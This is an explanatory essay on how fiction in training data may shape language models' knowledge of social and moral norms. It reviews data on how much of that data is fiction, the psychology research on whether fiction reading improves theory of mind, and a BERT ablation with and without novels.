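# What language models learn about social and moral norms from fiction

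## Fiction, norms and how a model learns from text

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their abilities from text that people wrote. Some of that text is fiction, including novels, short stories, scripts and fan fiction. Its characters lie, forgive, steal, keep promises and take revenge, and sometimes they get what they deserve. A model that trains on thousands of these works may pick up ideas about how people behave and how they ought to behave. Whether it does, and whether those ideas are sound, matters more now that companies let these models advise people and act for them.

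Some people expect training on fiction to do harm, since murder and betrayal are more common in novels than in most people's lives. Others expect it to do good, since few other texts describe people's thoughts and feelings in such depth. Both expectations depend on how a model learns from text.

### Predicting the next word

Suppose a model is being trained on a story that contains the sentence "Anna found a wallet and kept it." Given the text up to "and", the model assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It might give 15 percent to "opened", 10 percent to "kept", 8 percent to "returned" and almost nothing to "purple" (the story and numbers are invented). The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word, "kept". At 10 percent the penalty is −ln 0.10, or about 2.3. At 20 percent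 it would be about 1.6, and at 100 percent it would be zero. The program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that "kept" would get a somewhat higher probability in a similar context. It then repeats the process for "it" and each word that follows, through trillions of words of text.

Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, trace next-word prediction to the mathematician Claude Shannon, who in 1948 worked out the complexity of a message from how easily one can predict its next word. For decades, language models counted how often a word followed the previous one or two. Today's neural networks instead estimate the probability of each possible next word, which lets them handle sequences that never occurred in the training text and use up to millions of preceding words.

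The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If three in ten characters who find a wallet keep it, the best prediction is 30 percent, whatever real people do. But the model also uses context to make its predictions. If people who find wallets behave differently in police reports than in crime novels, a model that distinguishes the two kinds of text will have a lower average penalty than one that doesn't. Training could therefore lead a model to absorb the habits of fictional people in general, or to apply those habits only to fiction. Only experiments can show which of these happens, and how much.

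Developers train a model in stages. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its makers published all the training data. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretraining, the first and longest stage, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic documents, code and other text. Midtraining followed, on 100 billion tokens that lean towards mathematics, code and question answering. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for telling whether a given text was in a model's training data, describes this stage as further training on a smaller, higher-quality mixture with a falling learning rate, so that each new text changes the model less than the one before. A short extra stage then trained the model to handle long documents.

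Up to this point the model only continues text, and post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers show it examples of good answers, then pairs of better and worse answers, and then reward it for succeeding at tasks. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), an experiment on how writing about AI affects the models trained on it, followed the Olmo recipe for the first two steps, using 2.1 million examples and 150,000 pairs. This is far less data than pretraining uses, but all of it bears directly on how the model answers.

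### Fiction, narrative and falsehood

Fiction is text that both author and reader understand need not be factually true. This shared understanding separates it from falsehood. A forged medical study is meant to deceive its readers, but a novel about one is not. Checking individual sentences for accuracy would not show whether a text is fiction, because historical novels contain many true sentences and honest reports contain mistakes.

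Literary theorists have argued for fifty years about what the understanding consists of. In Roland and So's account, John Searle looked for it in what authors do, and Ann Banfield looked for it in grammar. Catherine Gallagher held that novels are about "nobody in particular", because a character's name refers to a type of person rather than an actual one. James Phelan and Richard Walsh see fiction as a way of communicating about the real world, in which readers go along with the characters while knowing that someone invented them for a purpose. On this last view, it isn't a mistake for readers to apply something from a novel to life, and it would be odd to demand that a model take nothing from fiction.

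Readers rely on a fictional frame, the cues that show a text is a story rather than a report. For a human reader, these include the cover, the bookshop shelf and the words "a novel". A language model has only the text, and often only part of it. Olmo 3 took in at most 8,192 tokens at a time during pretraining, perhaps 6,000 words, so a passage from the middle of a long novel would appear without the title page. The model has to infer that the passage is fiction from its style and content, which are usually enough.

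Narrative can be fiction or nonfiction. Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, define it as a structured sequence of events, seen from an agent's perspective in a concrete setting and told by a narrator. The events need not be invented, so memoirs and accounts of a bad job interview easily meet the definition. When they scored 13 million passages from Dolma, an open training collection, Reddit posts and old books from Project Gutenberg both rated high on filtering events through one person's point of view, while Wikipedia rated low. The number of narrative passages in a collection is therefore a poor measure of how much fiction it contains.

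To count fiction, researchers need a rule that a machine can apply. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) measured how often people ask chatbots for stories. They counted any request for something imaginative, speculative or "not grounded in real-world facts", a definition they call purposely broad, and found that 34 percent of conversations qualified. This definition works well enough for requests, but on web pages it would also count horoscopes and conspiracy theories as fiction, even though their writers may want readers to believe them.

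### Two kinds of norm

Anna's wallet raises two separate questions, how many people would keep it and what others would think of those who did. A descriptive norm is a belief about what people commonly do, while an injunctive norm is a belief about what people approve or disapprove of. The two often differ. Most drivers speed on some roads, for example, and many of them would still say that one shouldn't. A story can contain evidence of both kinds of norm. If Anna keeps the wallet and her sister stops speaking to her over it, the story adds one more instance of someone keeping a wallet, along with evidence that people disapprove.

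A model can learn a norm in three senses. It may have knowledge of the norm, which shows in its answers to questions about it. It may be able to apply the norm, for instance by recognising that a refund paid twice by mistake raises the same issue as a found wallet. Or it may tend to act on the norm, so that if put in charge of a shop's accounts, it would report the double refund. A model could have the knowledge and the ability without the tendency, as an embezzler does.

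Knowledge of norms is the easiest to measure. An early study, *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models* (Ramezani and Xu, 2023), took phrases such as "getting a divorce", added the name of a country, and compared the probabilities that GPT-3 gave to endings like "always justifiable" and "never justifiable". It compared the results with two surveys of moral opinion, one covering 55 countries and the other 40. Without a country name, the model's scores correlated at 0.85 with the ratings of English-speaking participants. With country names added, the correlation with the 55-country survey was 0.41. GPT-3 and these numbers are long out of date, but the design shows the limits of such a test. It covers only injunctive norms, such as how justifiable people find divorce, and not how many people divorce. It also doesn't show what the model would do if a user asked for help hiding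 assets from a spouse.

The distinction matters because training on novels could affect these things differently. It might make a model better at recognising a betrayal but also more inclined to plan one when it is supposed to be acting as an assistant.

### How much of the training data is fiction

OpenAI trained the first GPT, in 2018, entirely on fiction. Its dataset, BookCorpus, contained about 7,000 self-published novels, many of them romance or fantasy. Google's BERT, from the same year, added English Wikipedia. Roland and So retrained BERT with and without the novels, using one word of fiction for every three from Wikipedia, which they say roughly matches the original. Meta trained LLaMA, released in 2023, partly on some 170,000 books, and Roland and So cite the journalist Alex Reisner's finding that about a third of these were fiction. Fiction was therefore a minority of the books,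 and the books were only one of several sources, so the finding doesn't support the "massive preponderance" of fiction in training data that Roland and So infer from it.

Since then, web text has far outgrown every other source. The most useful figures come from *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025), which sorted 200 billion tokens of web text by topic and by format. The text was a cleaned sample from Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages that most developers draw on. The format "creative writing", which covers short stories, chapters of novels, poems and song lyrics, made up 1.9 percent. The topic "literature" made up 4.9 percent, but it is a poor measure of fiction because it includes criticism, linguistics and philosophy and leaves out some fiction. Under the paper's sorting instructions, for example, a book excerpt about a first date belongs to "social life".

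Even a 1.9 percent share of a one-trillion-token collection is 19 billion tokens. At about 130,000 tokens for a longish novel, that is the length of some 146,000 novels, more than ten times as many as any person has read.

Developers also change the share of fiction a great deal, mostly without meaning to, through choices they make for other reasons. They usually run web text through a quality filter. Wettig and colleagues found that a filter favouring educational pages cut creative writing to 1.3 percent, while another popular filter, which favours text resembling a reference set made up mostly of chatbot conversations, raised it to 5.4 percent. Creative writing fell to 0.3 percent in the mixture they calculated should do best on two standard tests of knowledge and common sense.

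Even when all of a model's training data is public, as with Olmo 3, it is hard to determine how much of it is fiction. Olmo 3's pretraining mixture has no separate source for books, and its developers shifted the web portion heavily towards science and software. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) report that 33 million of the mixture's 3.89 billion documents, or 0.8 percent, are labeled "literature". If that label follows the topic scheme of Wettig and colleagues, which Olmo 3's developers used to sort web pages, it includes essays about novels and misses many stories.

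*The Pile* (2021), an influential early open collection, considered including fan fiction, which amateurs write about characters from existing books, films and games. It called fan fiction a significant untapped resource but left it out because other sources were easier to obtain. It then left out Literotica, a site for erotic stories, partly because the site would have become its only source of short fiction and would probably have biased the model. Web crawls have since brought in some fan writing. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) lists fandom.com, which hosts fan-made encyclopedias about invented worlds, among the most frequent sites in Common Crawl, though its pages mostly describe stories rather than tell them. *FicSim* (2025), a research dataset, includes fan fiction stories with their writers' permission, whereas a web crawl copies public pages without asking each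 author.

Stories also appear in post-training data. Hamilton and Mimno counted 78,958 stories in Olmo 3's, most of them from logs of real conversations with chatbots. Fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and cartoons was prominent, as was adult material.

It is still largely unknown which books language models learn from. Among the lawful sources, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025), in *Institutional Books 1.0*, released 983,004 public-domain volumes from Harvard's library, about 242 billion tokens. "Language and literature", a class that includes more than fiction, makes up 24 percent of the full scanned collection. At least 60 percent of the collection dates from 1820 to 1920, so the norms in its novels are largely those of that period. Other books come from shadow libraries, which distribute them without regard to copyright. Mazières and Poibeau (2025), in *MajinBook*,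 put the combined catalogues of two of these libraries, LibGen and Z-Library, at 77.6 million items, and note that major AI companies have acknowledged, in academic papers and in court, that they used such sources.

Outsiders mostly cannot tell how much of this ended up in any particular commercial model, or how often the model was trained on it. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that for proprietary models and most openly downloadable ones, outsiders cannot know whether a given text was in pretraining. The survey also found no study of exactly how much narrative the training data contains. Johnson and colleagues have since mapped where narrative appears in Dolma, but they deliberately oversampled it, so their figures do not give its share of the whole. Fiction probably makes up a few percent at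 most of typical open web collections, and possibly a good deal more wherever a developer has added books in bulk.

Even knowing fiction's exact share of the training data would not show how much it influences a model. Hamilton and Mimno asked four current models for 20,000 stories and found that 88 percent contained at least one of eleven words, including "lighthouse" and the name Elias. Only 3.8 percent of the stories in Olmo 3's post-training data contained any of these words, and the words were rarer still in its pretraining text. A small set of documents had shaped the output far more than the rest, and Hamilton and Mimno do not yet know why.

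### The worry and its rival

The case for worrying about fiction runs through five claims, and it needs all of them.

1. Fiction is a material share of the training data.
2. Fiction overrepresents conflict, deception and transgression.
3. Models learn those frequencies without confining them to stories.
4. The effect survives post-training.
5. Curation would reduce the effect at acceptable cost.

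A person can find each claim likely and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion. Someone who gives each claim a 70 percent chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give the whole argument a chance of about 17 percent. This calculation is a little unfair to the argument, since most of the claims are matters of degree and even a weak effect could justify a remedy that takes little effort.

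Several of the claims use "overrepresents" without stating the comparison, which could be with daily life or with the rest of the training data. Novels surely contain too many murders compared with daily life. It is less obvious that they contain too many compared with the rest of the training data, because non-fiction is also affected by reporting bias, the tendency of text to mention unusual events more often, relative to their real frequency, than ordinary ones. Newspapers, for example, rarely report uneventful days. If the news is just as lurid as fiction, removing the novels would leave the model with much the same picture of daily life.

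The argument depends most on the claim that models apply what they learn from stories outside stories. Predicting treachery late in a thriller is reasonable, but it is a problem if the model also predicts that a user's business partner will be treacherous, or treats treachery as normal behavior for itself. A model's pretraining prior is what it predicts a character will do in a given situation, based only on its pretraining text. Post-training may replace this prior, or it may mask it in familiar situations and leave it in place for unfamiliar ones.

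Curation means any deliberate choice about which texts a model trains on, in what amount and in what form. Removing novels is the crudest version. Developers could also label stories as stories, rewrite them or add new ones, though each option has its own drawbacks.

The rival claim is that fiction teaches models to understand people and to judge conduct. Roland and So report that engineers who build these systems commonly believe the language of fiction is rich enough to cover all manner of social situations, and that this belief has gone mostly unexamined. The first part of the claim concerns social cognition, which is how people perceive, interpret and respond to one another. Novels spell out what characters believe, want and hide, which most web documents do not. The second part concerns injunctive norms. Stories show which acts lead to guilt, blame, forgiveness or punishment, and in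 what circumstances, in far more detail than a list of rules could.

Fiction might improve a model's knowledge of norms and its skill in applying them while also skewing its estimate of what people usually do. Both effects might come from the same passages, because a story in which nobody does anything wrong shows little about how people treat wrongdoers. If so, a developer who removed the transgressions from the training data would also remove much of the moral instruction.

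## Whether reading fiction improves people's social cognition

For about twenty years, psychologists have tested whether reading fiction makes people better at understanding others. People learn very differently from language models, so a benefit for human readers would not guarantee one for models.

Most of this research looks at two parts of social cognition, empathy and theory of mind. Empathy covers sharing and recognising what someone else feels. Theory of mind, also called mentalizing, is the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel. The two overlap, and researchers don't always agree on which a given test measures.

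### Practice or warm-up

The best-known reason to expect fiction to improve social cognition is the simulation account, which the psychologists Raymond Mar and Keith Oatley set out in 2008. Oatley later called fiction "the mind's flight simulator". Readers can practise dealing with a jealous husband, for example, without the real-life consequences, much as a trainee pilot can practise an engine failure without crashing. *Cognitive Effects and Correlates of Reading Fiction* (Wimmer, Currie and colleagues, 2024) explains why Mar and Oatley expected more from fiction than from true stories. Readers know the events are invented, so they can take a character's point of view from a safe distance. Authors also simplify social life, which makes its rules easier to see.

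*Fiction reading has a small positive impact on social cognition* (Dodell-Feder and Tamir, 2017) describes two ways reading fiction could help. Readers might exercise the mental skills they use to understand real people, or they might learn facts about how people think and how other cultures live. Some psychologists predict that nonfiction stories about people would help just as much in both ways.

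To separate these views, an experiment would have to compare a novel with a true story about people, and most experiments don't. In the longest trial for adults described below, the nonfiction was mainly about natural science, such as astronomy, which is typical of the field according to the paper. If the novel readers had done better, the reason might have been that they read about people rather than that they read fiction.

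How long a benefit lasts also matters. If reading works through practice, gains should build up over years and persist. It could instead work through priming, in which doing one thing makes a related thing easier soon afterwards. For example, someone who has just spent ten minutes following a character's thoughts may pay closer attention to people for a while. Priming should fade quickly, and a short story should produce about as much of it as a long one. Most experiments give people a few pages to read and test them immediately, so they can detect priming but provide little evidence about practice.

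### The 2013 experiments

Kidd and Castano (2013) made the subject famous with *Reading literary fiction improves theory of mind*, published in *Science*. They ran five experiments, randomly assigning what each participant read. The first compared literary fiction with nonfiction, and the other four compared it with popular fiction. Two of the experiments also included a group that read nothing. According to CultureCase (2014), a research digest from King's College London, the second experiment had 114 participants and the fifth had 356. The other three each had fewer than 114.

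Kidd and Castano expected a benefit from literary fiction only. They reasoned that literary authors create complicated characters and leave much unsaid, so readers have to work out what the characters think. Popular fiction more often follows the conventions of a genre such as crime or romance, and its characters are easier to predict.

Later studies relied most on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, which uses 36 photographs of actors' faces, cropped to show only the eyes. For each one, participants choose which of four words, such as "joking", "insisting", "amused" and "relaxed", best describes what the person is feeling or thinking. Kidd and Castano used this test in their third, fourth and fifth experiments. They also used photographs of whole faces in one experiment, and in others a task in which participants work out what a cartoon figure is thinking of or wants.

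People who had read literary fiction did better than the comparison groups. Kidd and Castano claimed only that reading it "temporarily enhances" theory of mind, which fits an effect of priming better than one of practice. The result was widely reported, according to OnFiction (2016), a blog on the psychology of fiction.

The eyes test is an odd way to measure what a novel teaches. Novels describe feelings in words and usually explain what caused them, whereas the test shows a photograph without context. The test also depends on vocabulary, and because some of the answer words are difficult, Dodell-Feder, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave participants a dictionary of them in *The Impact of Fiction Reading on Social Outcomes*. They also point out that every actor in the photographs is white, and that recognising a feeling from someone's eyes is only a small part of theory of mind.

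### Attempts to repeat the result

*Reading Literary Fiction Improves Theory of Mind*, an entry in the open-science group FORRT's atlas of replications, lists six attempts to repeat the finding. It classifies four as failures, one as mixed and one as a success.

Maria Panero and colleagues published the best-known failed replication in 2016. Three research groups that had each tried to replicate the original study combined their data, for a total of 792 participants. People who had read literary fiction did no better on the eyes test than people who had read popular fiction, nonfiction or nothing. Dalya Samur and colleagues then ran four experiments with a total of 1,006 participants and found no effect in any of them. A Dutch team led by Dijkstra had already failed to replicate the finding in 2015, using the same texts and methods. A 2018 project led by Colin Camerer, which repeated social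 science experiments published in *Nature* and *Science*, also failed to replicate it. Camerer's team collected more data after a first unsuccessful round, but FORRT still records the outcome as a failure.

van Kuijk, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2018), who reported the successful replication in *The effect of reading a short passage of literary fiction*, had begun with doubts. They first applied p-curve analysis to the original paper. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when this is below 0.05. Real effects tend to produce many p-values far below 0.05, so the evidence is weaker if most of them sit just under it. By this standard, the original paper's five experiments had low evidential value. The team then repeated part of the fifth experiment, comparing literary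 with popular fiction, and got results largely consistent with the original. But when they pooled their data with the original and the other published direct replications, the average effect was small and not significant.

Kidd and Castano objected that Panero's study had included people who did not read the texts, that its random assignment had failed, and that it had kept people who skipped a test of how much fiction they normally read. In their own online experiments, they had excluded participants who went through the text too fast. This is reasonable, since a story can't affect someone who skips it, but such exclusions can also create a difference where there is none. If literary texts are harder to get through, the people who finish them may be more patient on average than those who finish a thriller, and patient people may do better on any test. Panero and colleagues replied in *No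 support for the claim that literary fiction...* that the original pattern did not reappear even when Kidd and Castano reanalysed the data in their preferred way.

Kidd and Castano also ran three replications, registering their plans in advance so that they could not choose the analysis after seeing the data. They judged the results by the "small telescopes" method, which tests whether a failed replication is precise enough to rule out any effect that the original study could plausibly have detected. They counted one replication as a success and the other two as failures that were too imprecise to be informative. In one of the three, people who had read a lot in the past did better after reading literary fiction than after popular fiction, but the other two did not show this difference.

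### What an effect of 0.14 means

Researchers compare results from different tests by converting them to a common scale, usually Hedges' g. This is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals' scores vary. It includes a small correction that matters only when groups are tiny.

Suppose 100 people read a short story and average 29.5 out of 36 on the eyes test, while another 100 read an article and average 29.0. The standard deviation on this test was 3.7 points in the trial by Dodell-Feder and colleagues, so the effect would be (29.5 − 29.0) / 3.7, or about 0.14 standard deviations.

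The difference is half a photograph out of 36. If scores follow a bell curve, about 56 of the 100 story readers would score above the article group's average, compared with 50 if the story had no effect. A randomly chosen story reader would outscore a randomly chosen article reader about 54 percent of the time.

Such an effect is also hard to detect. Dodell-Feder and Tamir calculate that an experiment needs 551 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of finding an effect of 0.15. Kidd and Castano's largest experiment had 356 people in three groups, or about 119 per group, which gives about a 30 percent chance under the same assumptions. Even Panero's pooled study, with 342 literary readers and at most 189 people in any comparison group, would have had only about an even chance.

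The failed replications are therefore poor evidence against a tiny effect but strong evidence against the large one that made the news. *Empathy and perspective-taking in literary fiction* (Chang, 2026) gives the effect size on the eyes test in Kidd and Castano's fifth experiment as 0.52, or about two photographs out of 36. Panero's study would almost certainly have found an effect that large.

### Pooling the experiments

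In a meta-analysis, Dodell-Feder and Tamir pooled the results of 14 experiments that compared reading fiction with reading nonfiction or not reading, giving more weight to the more precise studies. The average effect was 0.15, with a 95 percent confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.02 to 0.29. They describe the effect as robust, and its size stayed between 0.12 and 0.19 when any one study was removed. Its statistical significance was less stable, since removing any one of four studies raised the p-value above 0.05. On the eyes test alone, the effect was 0.13 and not statistically significant.

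Wimmer and colleagues later combined the results of 70 experiments, in which about 5,600 people read fiction and about 5,500 were in comparison groups. The researchers registered their plans in advance and looked at a wider range of outcomes, including knowledge and moral thinking. The overall effect was again small, and it varied with the comparison group and the outcome.

| Results from Wimmer and colleagues | Effect (g) | 95 percent interval |
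|---|---|---|
| All experiments | 0.14 | 0.06 to 0.21 |
| Compared with reading nonfiction | 0.10 | 0.02 to 0.18 |
| Compared with reading nothing | 0.23 | 0.14 to 0.32 |
| Effect on empathy | 0.16 | 0.07 to 0.24 |
| Effect on theory of mind | 0.15 | 0.03 to 0.27 |
| Effect on moral thinking | 0.08 | −0.03 to 0.18 |
| Published studies | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.27 |
| Unpublished studies | 0.04 | −0.11 to 0.18 |

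The benefit of reading fiction is more than twice as large when compared with reading nothing as when compared with reading nonfiction, so part of it probably comes from reading anything. The advantage over nonfiction, about 0.10, is the best available estimate of what fiction adds, though some of that may come from reading about people.

The gap between published studies (0.18) and unpublished ones (0.04) is more worrying, because journals prefer positive results and researchers often don't submit disappointing ones. The gap just missed significance (p = 0.051), and only 20 of the 70 studies were unpublished. Other checks were more reassuring. Small studies did not report significantly larger effects than big ones, and the published p-values looked like those of a real effect. But Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge that such checks can't rule out a large number of unpublished null results.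 The earlier meta-analysis found a similar gap (0.19 against 0.08), which was also not significant.

If reading works through practice, longer texts should have larger effects. They didn't, which fits priming. But this isn't a strong test, because half of the reading assignments were between 1,500 and 6,000 words, and even if practice helps, reading 6,000 words instead of 1,500 in one sitting is unlikely to make a noticeable difference.

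The results for moral thinking are inconclusive, because the average effect did not differ significantly from either zero or the effect on empathy. Some of these experiments asked people to judge how permissible an action is when the intention behind it conflicts with its outcome, as when someone causes harm by accident.

### People who have read for years

Correlational studies can look at decades of reading, which no experiment can. To measure that reading, researchers often show people a list of names, including some fake ones to catch guessing, and ask which are authors. People who recognise many novelists have usually read many novels. The method also avoids asking people how much they read, which they may exaggerate.

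Micah Mumper and Richard Gerrig pooled 30 such studies in 2017. On a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one), fiction reading had a correlation of 0.21 with theory of mind and 0.07 with empathy. The figures for nonfiction were 0.09 and 0.05. Wimmer and colleagues covered 114 studies with about 30,500 people and found an average correlation of 0.16 between fiction reading and all the abilities they examined, including 0.11 for empathy and 0.09 for theory of mind. Their figure for theory of mind may be lower than Mumper and Gerrig's partly because Wimmer and colleagues count the eyes test as a measure of empathy, which most earlier researchers did not.

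Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation between people in one measure that the other statistically accounts for. That share is less than 3 percent for a correlation of 0.16 and about 1 percent for a correlation of 0.11.

Fiction reading had a much stronger correlation with verbal ability, at 0.43. Verbal ability could therefore explain the link between fiction and social understanding even if novels don't improve social understanding. People with large vocabularies may read more novels because they enjoy reading, and may also do well on tests that ask them to choose between subtle words for emotions. People who are already interested in others may also choose novels because novels are about people. Dodell-Feder and Tamir think causation may run in both directions, with socially skilled people reading more and improving further as a result.

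Some studies have tried to rule out such explanations. Mar and colleagues found in 2009 that a small correlation remained after they controlled for personality and gender. Following people over time also helps, because it shows whether the reading or the social skills came first. Schwerin, Lenhart and Richter (2025), in *Short-Term Effects of Fiction on Social-Cognitive Skills*, describe a study of a representative sample of German adolescents. Those who read modern classics were more helpful and better adjusted socially later on, but leisure reading in general predicted neither. Teenagers who read modern classics probably differ from their classmates in many other ways, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

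*Canonical Feelings*, a conference poster by Bal and Unlutabak (2026), reports that exposure to literary fiction predicted empathy but not theory of mind among 258 Turkish university students. Mumper and Gerrig had found a larger correlation with theory of mind than with empathy. The poster describes one modest sample, but the disagreement suggests that the pattern depends on which tests a study uses and which readers it samples.

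### Weeks of reading

The best way to test the practice account is to assign people at random to read a lot. Dodell-Feder and colleagues did this for four weeks with 287 people aged 18 to 25, assigning them to read fiction, read nonfiction or avoid reading for pleasure. Both reading groups were to read for 45 minutes a day, five days a week, for a total of 15 hours. The fiction was classic short stories and novellas by writers such as Chekhov. Participants mostly kept to the schedule, and 210 provided complete outcome data.

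The researchers combined several measures for each outcome so that the result would not depend on the eyes test alone. For theory of mind, they added a task on recognising facial expressions and one on judging people's intentions. Questionnaires covered empathy, loneliness, social support and how many people participants saw regularly.

The fiction readers did not outperform either of the other groups on any of the three outcomes. The only significant difference was that nonfiction readers scored higher on empathy than people who had avoided reading, and the simulation account does not predict that reading about astronomy would increase empathy. People who had read more fiction over their lives did not score higher on the combined measure of theory of mind, though they did slightly better on the eyes test alone, with a correlation of 0.14. Some of the earlier correlations may therefore reflect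 performance on that test more than an understanding of people.

The trial has limits. With about 70 people per group, it could have missed an effect of 0.14 or even a considerably larger one. Participants could still watch television dramas or read novels for a course. The final tests took place within several days of the last reading period, by which time any priming would have worn off. Four weeks may also be too short to improve a skill that people have practised on friends and relatives since childhood. Still, the trial was a much better test of whether practice through reading improves social cognition than a ten-minute story is, and it found no sign of improvement.

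*Fiction Stories and Social Cognition* reports two experiments that found no difference between reading groups in social or moral cognition. In one, 340 people read a short text. In the other, 104 people each read an entire book over seven days and took the tests before reading, afterwards and again a week later. However, one earlier study that assigned a whole book reported some of the largest effects in the field.

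Results with children look better. *Reading about minds* (Eekhof, van Krieken and Willems, 2022) describes a programme in German after-school centres in which children aged seven to nine read together for eight 90-minute sessions. Afterwards they knew more words for emotions and were better at identifying feelings, including concealed ones. But children who read together also hear one another's reactions, and an adult may explain what a character is feeling, so the improvement could come largely from being with other people and talking about the stories.

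### The newest studies

In 2025, Schwerin and colleagues revisited the claim that literary fiction improves social cognition more than popular fiction does. In earlier experiments, the literary and popular stories often differed in subject as well as style. In this one, 744 adults read either a literary or a popular story on the same topic. The two groups did not differ in empathy or theory of mind, and readers rated the popular story as more likely to influence their attitudes. Since everyone read fiction, the experiment can't show whether fiction in general helps, but it makes it less likely that a benefit depends on literary quality.

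A meta-analysis from September 2026 is more favourable. Chang pooled 14 effects from 12 studies and arrived at 0.23, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.35. That is well above the figure from Wimmer and colleagues, and it would be important if it were reliable. It isn't, for several reasons:

- Some of the 14 effects do not measure the effect of reading fiction. One is the correlation between how central morality is to teenagers' sense of themselves and how helpfully they behave. Another compares readers who were absorbed in a story with readers who were less absorbed.
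- Three of the 14 come from a single survey of Chinese adolescents, although the abstract calls the effects independent.
- The pool mixes experiments with correlations, so the average can't be read as what reading causes.
- The "pooled" correlation of 0.20 for theory of mind, and the interval around it, are identical to those of one study from 2006.
- The replications by Panero, van Kuijk and Camerer are missing, and so is the four-week trial. Three of these four found no benefit.

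The data also show signs of careless entry. One row lists a sample of 69 people with a test statistic that would require more than 800. Chang also did not register the plans in advance. The earlier meta-analysis by Wimmer and colleagues covers almost six times as many experiments and deserves much more weight.

### Size, cause and direction

The experiments suggest that reading a short piece of fiction probably improves people's performance on tests of empathy and theory of mind, but only slightly and for a short time. The average of 0.14 probably overstates the effect of fiction itself, because it includes comparisons with reading nothing and because the unpublished studies suggest that the true figure may be lower. A figure between zero and 0.10 seems more likely, although some stories may do more for some readers. About 70 percent of the variation in results comes from real differences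 between the studies rather than chance, and most of those differences are still unexplained.

If the improvement is real, reading caused it, because participants were randomly assigned. But few experiments used true stories about people as the comparison, so they don't show that the improvement depends on the stories being fictional. Nobody has shown that reading fiction causes lasting gains, although people who read a lot of it do understand others slightly better on average. The few longer trials with adults mostly found no improvement, but they were too small to settle the question. Dodell-Feder and Tamir argue that even a small gain would be worthwhile because reading is cheap and most people tolerate it well, but this is true only if the gain lasts beyond the afternoon.

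Researchers have also looked mainly for benefits. Only about a fifth of the results that Wimmer and colleagues pooled concerned anything undesirable, such as prejudice. They had to leave out many experiments on false beliefs that readers pick up from stories, because those lacked a comparison group that read no fiction. Some philosophers expect harm as well as good. Gregory Currie suggests that people who have felt deeply for a character might feel that they have done their share, and then care less about real people. Kris Goffin and Stacie Friend argue that fiction is more likely to strengthen prejudices than to weaken them. There is too little evidence to say whether either is right.

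Even a clear improvement in theory of mind would not show that readers had become kinder or better judges of conduct, because a con artist needs to know what other people believe and want at least as much as a nurse does.

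## What novels add to a model's grasp of people

A common argument that fiction should help models understand people relies on an analogy with human readers, and every step of it needs qualifying. People reason that fiction helps readers understand others and models read fiction, so it should help models too.

Fiction helps human readers understand people only a little better, and perhaps not for long. But the adults in the experiments already had years of practice with real people, which a model lacks. Nearly everything a model can learn about jealousy or tact comes from human writing, including thousands of novels, so fiction could help it a great deal even if it doesn't help adults.

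Even clear evidence that fiction helps people understand others wouldn't show that it helps a model. If stories work on readers by priming, training has no obvious equivalent. Readers also draw on their own experience. Someone who has been humiliated can recognise humiliation in a character who merely goes quiet at dinner, whereas a model has to learn that connection from other texts.

Training rewards a model only for predicting words, so "models read fiction" is also a loose description. But prediction suggests a better argument than the analogy. Suppose Anna moves a letter from the desk to a drawer while her husband is out, and he comes home to look for it. In the next sentence, he probably opens the desk. A model that tracks where he believes the letter is will predict that sentence better than one that tracks only where the letter actually is, so training on such scenes rewards something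 like theory of mind.

That argument has gaps too. Novelists often say outright that a character doesn't know something, so a model can predict the text well without working that out. Memoirs, advice forums and court transcripts also describe what people wanted and what they wrongly believed. A developer therefore needs to know how much novels add to a collection that already contains these other texts. Developers can measure this with an ablation, which here means training otherwise identical models with and without novels.

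### BERT with and without novels

Roland and So ran the most informative ablation on people as characters. They trained two copies of BERT on 2 billion words each. The first copy's text came entirely from Wikipedia. For the second, they replaced a quarter of the Wikipedia text with 500 million words from novels on Smashwords, a site for self-published books.

BERT predicts a missing word from the words on both sides of it. Roland and So hid one word at a time in 100-word passages that neither model had trained on, then checked each model's best guess. On passages from novels, the Wikipedia-only model was right 54 percent of the time and the model trained with novels 66 percent. On Wikipedia passages, the Wikipedia-only model did slightly better, at 65 percent compared with 63 percent.

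Accuracy doesn't measure how confident a model was, so Roland and So also compared the models' average logarithmic penalty. On novels, it fell from 2.38 to 1.66 when the training data included fiction. That is a gain of about 1.03 bits per word, which means the typical probability given to the correct word roughly doubled, from about 9 percent in the Wikipedia-only model to about 19 percent in the model with novels. On Wikipedia passages, the penalty rose from 1.72 to 1.88, a loss of about 0.23 bits per word, and the typical probability fell from about 18 percent to 15 percent.

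A gain of one bit per word is large, but most of it may only reflect that novels differ from encyclopedias. Training on tax law would likewise make a model much better at predicting tax law.

Novels also improved predictions of a couple of dozen words on Wikipedia itself, even though the model had been trained on less of it. Many were pronouns, such as "you", "she", "him" and "them". Others were "know" and "want", "eyes", the modal verbs "could" and "would", words that go with dialogue ("say", "asks"), and "something", "anything" and "nothing". Roland and So emphasize the pronouns. A name can appear without earlier mention, but "her" refers to someone the text has already introduced, so predicting it well requires keeping track of a person from one sentence to the next. Predictions of names got worse, and "michelle" and "ronnie" were among the five words whose predictions worsened most.

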